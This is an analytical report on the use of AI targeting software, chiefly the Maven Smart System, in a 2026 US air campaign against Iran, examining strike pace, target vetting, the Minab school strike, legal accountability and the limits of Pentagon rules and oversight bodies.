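With dynamic targets, software had to help find the target as well as sort it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters on 31 March that US forces had carried out 200 dynamic strikes the previous night, in a briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Caine added that control of the air was letting US forces turn increasingly to mobile targets. Hegseth used "dynamic" for any target that pilots receive during their flight, which could include a factory that had been on file for years. Some of the 4,000 may therefore have been known already.

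Officials have listed mostly the kinds of targets that a target database holds, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House claimed that everything US forces struck was a legitimate military target. News organisations reported that civilian buildings were among those destroyed, and a school in the town of Minab was hit on the first day.

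Cooper responded to worries about AI by saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The press accounts don't contradict this, because a person can approve every strike on a list that software has assembled and ranked. But his statement leaves out how the approvals worked. A three-star commander usually signs off on targets for American strikes. One officer approving 1,000 targets separately in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours, so commanders must have approved many targets beforehand, in batches or through deputies.

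### How much checking was possible?

The whole campaign averaged 342 targets a day, or about one every four minutes. Like Stanley's figure for the first four days, this measures the pace of strikes, not the time anyone spent checking them.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an analyst needs one hour to vet a target.

| Targets to vet | Analyst-hours | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| First day (1,000) | 1,000 | 125 |
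| Average day (342) | 342 | 43 |
| All planned targets (9,000) | 9,000 | 1,125 |
| One night of 200 dynamic strikes | 200 | 25 |

Five analysts could have finished the 125 shifts of vetting for the first day's targets in five working weeks before the war, and 45 could have vetted all 9,000 planned targets in the same time. That is a modest effort for a military that had been preparing for this war for decades. Where targets were planned in advance, a high strike rate is therefore poor evidence of careless review.

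The "thousands of hours" that the Israeli military mentioned were spread across thousands of targets. If the two countries spent 5,000 hours on 10,000 sites, they had an average of half an hour to find and check each one.

Even a thorough target review can go out of date before the strike. Three people familiar with the American vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. The military was sending in extra analysts to vet targets while the war was under way.

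A second look just before the war would have taken much less time than full vetting. At five minutes per target, comparing the records of all 9,000 planned targets with the newest satellite images would take 750 hours of analysts' time, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. An image can show a new wall, a separate entrance or a playground, though not what people do inside a building. The check requires a recent image and someone assigned to look at it.

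Intelligence on dynamic targets is fresh, but no one can review these targets before they turn up. If the 200 strikes of one night were spread evenly over 12 hours, a new target came up every 3.6 minutes. Ten teams working in parallel would each have had 36 minutes per target to find it, identify it, look for civilians nearby and get a weapon there. Thirty teams would have had nearly two hours. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of teams, so outsiders can't tell whether these checks were thorough.

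More analysts would help with both planned and dynamic targets, but they would have to do different work. They would be most useful checking what has changed since the last review of a planned target, and whether the software has correctly labelled the object on the screen when the target is dynamic.

### Faster decisions, and whether they were better

Cooper said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also promotes AI as a way to make better decisions faster. Klare reports that military officials value the speed because it lets them keep hitting Iranian forces before they can recover.

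Good evidence supports the "faster" half of this claim. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer, reports that the head of Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time it took to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 250 kilometres in 25 minutes, so under the old process it could have flown past an Iranian missile battery before the crew heard about it. This use of AI protects crews without requiring software to choose targets.

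Speed can also make strikes on mobile targets more accurate. If a launcher drives away while officers are still discussing it, the bomb may hit an empty yard or people who have arrived since. A factory doesn't move, so deciding to bomb it in two minutes instead of two hours rarely improves the decision.

There is much less evidence that decisions were better overall. CENTCOM has published how many targets it struck but apparently not how many it misidentified. Brennan, who is broadly positive about the technology, argues that analysts still have to know when to question a machine's recommendation. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies the existing process.

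Lewis is less concerned with whether a person or a machine decides than with whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He said armed forces rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them. His criticism seems practical, since the software that reviews strike damage to plan the next attack could presumably also flag signs that a strike hit the wrong building.

### Did 13,000 targets bring success?

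Cooper told senators in May that his forces had achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power, according to the Department of War's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran*. Caine said the forces had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air-defence systems. American and Israeli aircraft flew over Iran largely unchallenged.

The state of Iran's missiles was harder to establish. In late March President Trump said that 90% of its missiles and launchers were gone. *As officials again say Iran war could soon end* (Price, 2026) reports that by mid-May he put the figure for missiles at 82%. If the two figures are comparable, the estimated share Iran had left rose from 10% to 18%, perhaps because Iran had repaired or dug out some missiles, or because the first estimate was too high. Press reports also described intelligence assessments that Iran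 had kept most of its prewar missile capacity. Cooper flatly rejected them in his testimony, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. In June Iran fired missiles at three American allies in the Gulf.

Officials could count the targets they had struck to the nearest thousand, but they disagreed about whether Iran had lost most of its missiles. A strike on a storage site adds one to the target count whether the site held fifty missiles or none.

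Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks this confusion did real damage. He told O'Connor that the targeting systems are mainly meant to produce as many valuable military targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. He said leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when speed and scale did not bring victory. He also warned that mistakes were inevitable because reviewers had very little time.

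Feldstein is right that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of success, but it is less clear that AI is to blame. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed "yet again" in Iran even with AI's help, which implies that it had also failed before AI. The administration's aims expanded and shifted during the war, according to Price, and no targeting software could have fixed that. AI may still have made it more tempting to judge the war by its target count, because a leader who can have 1,000 targets struck in a day may put off asking what the strikes are for.

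Events in July give Feldstein some support. US forces spent two weeks bombing around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil travels. One wave of strikes, on 16 July, hit dozens of targets, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Successfully Completes New Strikes in Iran* (2026). Cooper then advised the White House to stop. He said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but that the designated targets were "mostly exhausted", according to two sources in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Trump paused the strikes on 24 July.

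O'Connor presents this as the list of targets in Iran running out, but in the Axios report Cooper was talking only about the two-week campaign around the strait. He also mentioned the 20% of targets left over from the main campaign as a possible next step if Trump wanted to return to major combat. Still, even with the fastest targeting system in history, Cooper had concluded that there was no point in carrying on as before. His advice shows that he didn't confuse the pace of strikes with success.

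Caine privately warned Hegseth and Trump that a shortage of interceptors could make it harder to protect US forces and allies from attack. Maven can shorten the time it takes to choose a target, but it can't make up for that shortage.

### From a wartime tool to a permanent programme

Stanley drew a similar lesson in September, telling a conference that the Pentagon had often underestimated how long wars would last and wasn't good at linking its combat data to its supply chains. He said the department was "really good" at using AI tactically, but he now wanted data that would help it prepare for a war of 90, 120 or 180 days.

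Maven now also supports logistics, budgeting and checks on whether units are ready to fight, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, linked the increase to the war. Like NATO's user count, this figure doesn't separate people who choose targets from other users, including those who now use Maven for office work.

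On 9 March, in the second week of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record is formally approved and has its own place in the Pentagon's budget, which makes it harder to cancel. The part of Maven that analyses imagery had held this status since 2023, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). Feinberg put the Pentagon's AI office in charge of the wider system and the Army in charge of its contracts.

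Feinberg also promised rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for the system's performance in his memo, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ArcaMax. These promises matter more for the people being bombed than the budget status does. It is odd that the Pentagon was still promising them after it had used the software to help strike thousands of targets.

It isn't clear that the Pentagon met its deadline. In August, an official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that the Pentagon was still "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". No public announcement since then seems to confirm that Maven got its new status or that the testing standards exist.

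The expansion went ahead anyway. Since 1 October, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to give authorised staff their own Maven accounts, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon has asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access in fiscal year 2027. That one-year request exceeds the nearly $1.3 billion ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract through 2029, although it may cover more than Palantir's licences. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reports.

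### Iran's complaint at the United Nations

According to International Business Times, Iran's ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, named Maven and Claude at the UN Security Council on 24 November. He argued that neither advanced technology nor private companies could shield the United States and Israel from responsibility for breaking international law, and he called for individuals to face criminal charges over attacks on civilians.

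American officials had publicly praised Maven's role for months, so its use by US forces is hardly in dispute. Whether particular strikes were unlawful remains contested, and the use of Maven does little to prove that they were. No treaty forbids using such a system to plan attacks, and as in Gaza, whether a strike was lawful depends on what the people who ordered it knew and checked. Darzi also told the council that technology should serve only peaceful purposes, a position inconsistent with Iran's own missile attacks on its neighbours at the time.

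His point about responsibility is nonetheless sound. If an officer approved a strike because Maven had ranked the target highly, the officer and the state would still have to answer for it. But prosecutors would need records of what the officer saw on the screen and how long the review took, and the United States holds those records.

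## The Minab school strike: what failed and who could have caught it

The US military, a UN mission, journalists and human rights groups have investigated the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town about 25 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz. Most of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran will probably never be investigated individually. The investigations of the school strike make it possible to trace one error from a change on the ground to a missile strike about ten years later. But much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has kept its own report secret.

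### The morning of 28 February

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed*, bombs started falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school phoned parents to fetch their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who told him their father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

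The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US warships carry. Neither Iran nor Israel has any (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran and suggested on 9 March that it might have Tomahawks, but no US official has offered evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

It is still unclear how many missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the weeks after the strike, describes three hits. In that account, the principal moved the children to a prayer room after the first hit, and the second struck that room. Bloomberg later reported that two missiles hit the school and the ground beside it. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so several other missiles evidently hit the intended target, the neighbouring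 Revolutionary Guard navy base.

Sources also differ on the death toll. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports a detailed breakdown from Minab's prosecutor. Airwars spent months identifying victims from public sources. Other Iranian figures appear in The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and a CNN article by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

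| Who counted | People killed | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | No total given | 150 students | The Times of Israel |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 | Associated Press |
| Iranian authorities, in March | At least 175 | Not given | Human Rights Watch |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

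State media's figure of 168 children may be the total number of deaths, which someone later mistook for the number of children. The Associated Press reports 168 as the total, which would match the top of Airwars' range. The Iranian prosecutor counted 156 deaths and had no obvious reason to understate the toll, and Airwars has identified 157 of the dead. The best-supported figure is therefore 156 or 157 deaths, including just over 120 children.

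### How the school stayed on the target list

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the naval base are part of the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The watchtowers had gone, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were pink and blue. The school also had a website for years.

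But the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. The likely reason, according to The New York Times (2026), is that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and had never made Iran's navy a top priority. When Trump made the navy a priority of the war, a site that few people had reason to recheck in peacetime became an urgent target.

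One analyst caught the mistake in 2019 and recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to MIDB, the database from which staff develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts looked at the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises this account from a Los Angeles Times report, and a US official gave the Associated Press a similar one.

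MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Commanders had evidence of the problem even earlier, when some of the target data they used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

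Whether MARS would have saved the school depends on what it was connected to. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database. If the 2019 tool had remained separate from MARS as well, the new system would have held the same wrong label.

Old images don't fully explain the error either. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the images behind the strike were seven years old. That is about 28 times the 90-day limit in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 rules for estimating civilian harm, though later rules may differ. But the fence was up by 2016, so an image from 2019 should have shown it. Someone either didn't look closely or saw the fence without realising what it meant.

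### The last chances to catch it

Before the war, software warned commanders that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and included repeated requests to verify the intelligence again.

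Someone might innocently ignore such a warning if thousands of records carry the same one, because it doesn't distinguish a base that has opened a school from one where nothing has changed. But commanders could have asked analysts to check a recent image for every record with a warning, which would have taken a few minutes each. This was probably the best remaining chance to save the school, because nobody had to suspect that particular building first.

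Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, the optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it isn't clear whether anyone requested it for the Minab site. Vetting might not have helped, since the DIA contributes to it and earlier reviews of the building had left the label unchanged.

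*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, describes one more review of each target, normally done in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If a reviewer noticed an anomaly, computer vision software could compare old and new images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer who saw only the current image, with a file that listed the building as military, had little reason to ask for a comparison, so the software best suited to finding the new fence may never have run.

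Just Security notes that a military lawyer would have had the same problem, because the legal review would also have relied on the DIA's label.

The no-strike list should have protected the school, whatever the target file contained. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. Updating the list had been part of the office's job until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. The US official who spoke to the Associated Press said the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school.

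### Did AI cause the strike?

Someone who blames AI for the strike might mean that software chose the school, that it sped up a human error, or that staff expected it to make a check it didn't make, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

There is little evidence that AI chose the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But the Minab building was labelled years before Claude was used in Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", though it helps other software identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the naval base was a known, fixed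 target.

Maven could still have affected whether the base ranked high enough for US forces to strike it. But the president wanted to destroy Iran's navy, so people might well have ranked the base highly without any software. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, and officials said early on that this was unlikely. The Pentagon has not released records that would let outsiders check.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more images and documents than people can. This is plausible for a system instructed to compare each target with old images and public maps, but it isn't a reason to think that AI makes targeting safer in general. US forces were already using Maven, with its computer vision and a language model, when they struck the school.

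The claim that AI sped up a human error is more convincing, since Maven let staff prepare strikes in minutes. Just Security argues that if Maven took in old DIA labels without verifying them, it "may have laundered" the error by making it look like fresh analysis. An officer who sees a building on a modern map, with coordinates and a recommended weapon beside it, could easily assume somebody has checked it recently.

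But speed can't have been the whole cause, because the base was a fixed site that planners had chosen beforehand. A slower campaign with the same database could still have hit the school, on the third day instead of the first. Outdated information also caused disasters long before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, the 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and the 2021 strike in Kabul.

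The most specific claim is that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, and it didn't. The claim comes from Kalinin (2026), who summarised a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation for the Ukrainian news site Focus. Bloomberg based its investigation on officials who knew about the Pentagon's inquiry. The expectation was understandable because Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, but combining sources on one screen is different from checking whether they agree. If the tool holding the 2019 note wasn't one of those sources, Maven couldn't have found the note.

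Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the original data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The first point is partly fair, since the DIA wrote the label and commanders approved the target. But a supplier should know what users think its software does, especially when training them to use it in a war. The Pentagon had the greater duty, because it decides which checks its officers may leave to a machine. Neither has published the instructions staff received about old data, which would show whether the misunderstanding was reasonable.

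The CNN and Bloomberg reports could both be true, although one describes commanders ignoring warnings and the other describes staff waiting for warnings that never came. Software can easily flag a record that nobody has reviewed for years, but detecting that a record contradicts a newer image is much harder. The reports may also describe different people, with some staff trusting Maven while their commanders dismissed the warnings. Public accounts don't establish whether Maven or another program produced the warnings.

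According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unreleased findings blamed flawed intelligence, old images and an overreliance on AI. This account is second-hand, and the site is openly hostile to Trump. If the account is accurate, the military's own investigators gave AI some of the blame. But the term "overreliance" criticizes how people used the software, and it fits either the claim about speed or the claim about a missing check.

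Some targeting experts want more automation in response. One proposal is to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. If such a program flagged 5% of the 9,000 planned targets, analysts would have 450 to examine. At ten minutes each, that would be 75 hours of work, which a team of ten could finish in a day. The program would miss places that aren't on public maps, but the Minab school had been easy to find online for years.

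Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. More software can't replace the people who are supposed to check what it flags, and Shanahan described targeting as a dying career field for which he could barely find people as early as 2017.

### What the Pentagon did with its findings

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. Analysts finished these within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July,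 which CNN's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

The sources thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the political damage. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the general who led the DIA later lost his job. A US official gave a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed a general from outside CENTCOM to investigate, and the official said this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike.

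This is partly defensible, because the DIA would have been assessing the results of its own mistake. But CENTCOM also restricted the interviews from the inquiry to a handful of officers. US forces were still bombing Iran in July, so commanders may have been choosing targets from the same database without knowing exactly how it had failed. An inquiry can pass on an urgent safety warning without losing its independence.

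The general submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information.

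Officials said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes. That is probably true, but the Pentagon could still have admitted responsibility. After the 2021 strike in Kabul, it did so and gave details of the operation in less than a month. Trump kept changing his account. In June he said "Mistakes are made", and later that month, "I don't think it was us." In July he doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report.

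According to Crust News, Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold the report until after the congressional elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, and it seems to have remained unreleased in early December.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions in a report dated 14 September. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes by striking the school and a sports facility. The sports facility was in the town of Lamerd, and the two strikes killed at least 177 people, according to *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Gritten, 2026). The mission also concluded that Iran's government had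 committed crimes against humanity while suppressing protests, so it is hard to dismiss its work as Iranian propaganda. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The State Department later said it did not consider the report credible.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. The mission's conclusion justifies a prosecutor's investigation but does not prove that any particular officer is guilty.

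### Did commanders take feasible precautions?

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available. A crew under fire may have only seconds to identify a vehicle, but planners had weeks or years to check the Minab base. Satellites could photograph it without risk, and evidence of a school there was public. Human Rights Watch and Just Security both consider the failure to verify the building hard or impossible to reconcile with this duty.

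The best defence is that officers can act only on what they know. The United States treats an attack as lawful if the people behind it reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. An officer at CENTCOM can't investigate every building in Iran and has to trust the DIA to some extent. Relying on its label might have been reasonable if there had been no warning. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had received software warnings that the data was old and went ahead because checking would have taken too long. That makes the good-faith defence much weaker for those commanders, though not for a junior officer who never saw the warnings.

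With a correct database entry, planners would still have had a duty to take precautions, because the naval base, though a lawful target, was next to a school. They could have struck the base at night, when the classrooms were empty, or avoided hitting the buildings closest to the school.

It is harder to show that the strike was a war crime. Just Security argues that under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would have to prove intent and knowledge, and that even gross negligence would not be enough. Human Rights Watch uses a broader test that includes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness in a 2003 judgment on attacks against civilians. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the UN mission concluded that US forces had acted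 recklessly and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".

The case depends largely on what the commanders understood when they bypassed the warnings. Someone who knows that many records are out of date knows that some targets may no longer be military, but not necessarily that one of them is a school. In an analysis published before CNN reported the warnings, Just Security said that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong label. The warnings CNN reported were more general.

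The number of missiles could also matter. If someone saw that the first had hit a school and still allowed another to follow, the failure would be much more serious than an outdated record. If all the missiles were already on their way, there may have been no chance to reconsider.

A court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic than a war crimes trial, according to Just Security. A military prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out, even if only through negligence. Prosecutors would struggle to hold one person responsible for ten years of missed updates. The officers who bypassed the warnings would be easier to identify, if the records still exist. But the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so prosecutors could not bring it against a civilian analyst who left the label unchanged or anyone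 at Palantir.

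## Rules and oversight bodies: what covers these systems and what does not

Rules on testing and review are meant to prevent strikes like the one on Minab, whereas a prosecutor can act only after one. The main American rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover most of the software that helped plan the Iran campaign, because that software isn't a weapon. Other offices could have checked it, but in 2025 the Trump administration cut their staff or fired the people in charge.

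### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that it was meant to reduce the risk of unintended attacks caused by coding errors, enemy hacking or misunderstandings between people and machines. The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023.

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current public text, is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by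 itself. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each attack. For example, a commander could exercise judgment by choosing where and when drones hunt for missile launchers, without ever seeing a launcher.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". That flexibility is useful because a Phalanx crew has seconds to react, while a bomber crew may have hours. But it also makes it hard to show that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

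Other requirements are firmer. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. To show why an adaptive enemy matters, Crootof describes a test in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained a system to recognise Marines and then asked eight of them to get past it. All eight got past undetected, some by somersaulting, some by hiding under a cardboard box and one by pretending to be a fir tree.

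An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages. The third approval comes from the research chief for development and from the acquisition chief for fielding. A substantial change to the algorithm, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

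Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked. Another covers supervised defences for bases, ships and vehicles, if they are meant to shoot at objects and not people. Phalanx qualifies, and a Patriot battery meant to intercept missiles presumably does too. Patriots killed three airmen in 2003, but the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to hit.

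No part of the Pentagon triggered the full review in its first ten years, as Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of rewriting the directive, confirmed in 2022, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The prospect of a review may have discouraged some bad proposals, but no one can count them. The 2023 version of the directive added a working group to advise developers on whether their systems needed a review. When reporters asked which systems the group was discussing, Horowitz replied, "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

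### Why targeting software escapes it

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System ranks targets and matches them with weapons, but it doesn't fire anything. Software that helps put thousands of buildings on a target list therefore needs no signatures under this directive, although a drone that chooses between two trucks may need six. The reasoning is that a person approves each target on the list, but human approval did not prevent the strike at Minab.

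Other rules still apply to Maven. The law of war covers every strike, and the Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing throughout a system's life. But the principles don't require senior officials to certify that a system meets them before the military uses it in war.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, though a loose definition could also cover translation tools and office chatbots. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill is more precise. It would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development and the choice of weapons.

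Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said human planning teams have built-in checks because people with different expertise work on the same plan, while it is almost impossible to trace how AI reaches a decision. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender also wants Congress involved but worries that it won't loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. Congress could tie the restrictions to measured error rates, so that they ease automatically as errors fall.

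### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when AI recommends the targets, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had anyone assigned to work on civilian harm. He also warned that an allied country might close its bases to US forces if an American weapon killed people there, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack.

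The 90 days ended on 3 September. Three months later, no revised directive seems to be public, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, so some lawmakers may know which happened.

Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he wasn't very worried about an update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. This argument is fairly good for weapons, since an unreliable weapon endangers the soldiers beside it. It is less convincing for targeting software, whose mistakes mostly kill people in another country. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

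The Pentagon has been much clearer about its timetable for using these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners want it working by 1 October 2027 and intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. According to their memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

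### Testers, lawyers, advisers and inspectors

The figures below for the civilian-harm programme come from the investigative news organisation ProPublica, which interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials soon after the Minab strike.

| Check | Before 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent weapons testing | About 94 staff | In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut to 46 |
| Military lawyers | A top lawyer in each service | Hegseth fired top lawyers in February 2025 |
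| Civilian-harm programme | About 200 staff | About 90% had gone by March 2026 |
| Pentagon inspector general | A Senate-confirmed head | Trump fired him in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others |

The testing office, DOT&E, judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes. When Hegseth cut the office, he cited an internal review that found redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops, and he expected to save about $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so DOT&E is valuable because it is independent of them. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by another two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

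Hegseth has described military lawyers as "roadblocks". Thousands of them still review strikes, so firing those at the top didn't remove the legal check, but it may have made junior lawyers more reluctant to object. Nobody publishes how often they object, so outsiders can't tell whether that has changed.

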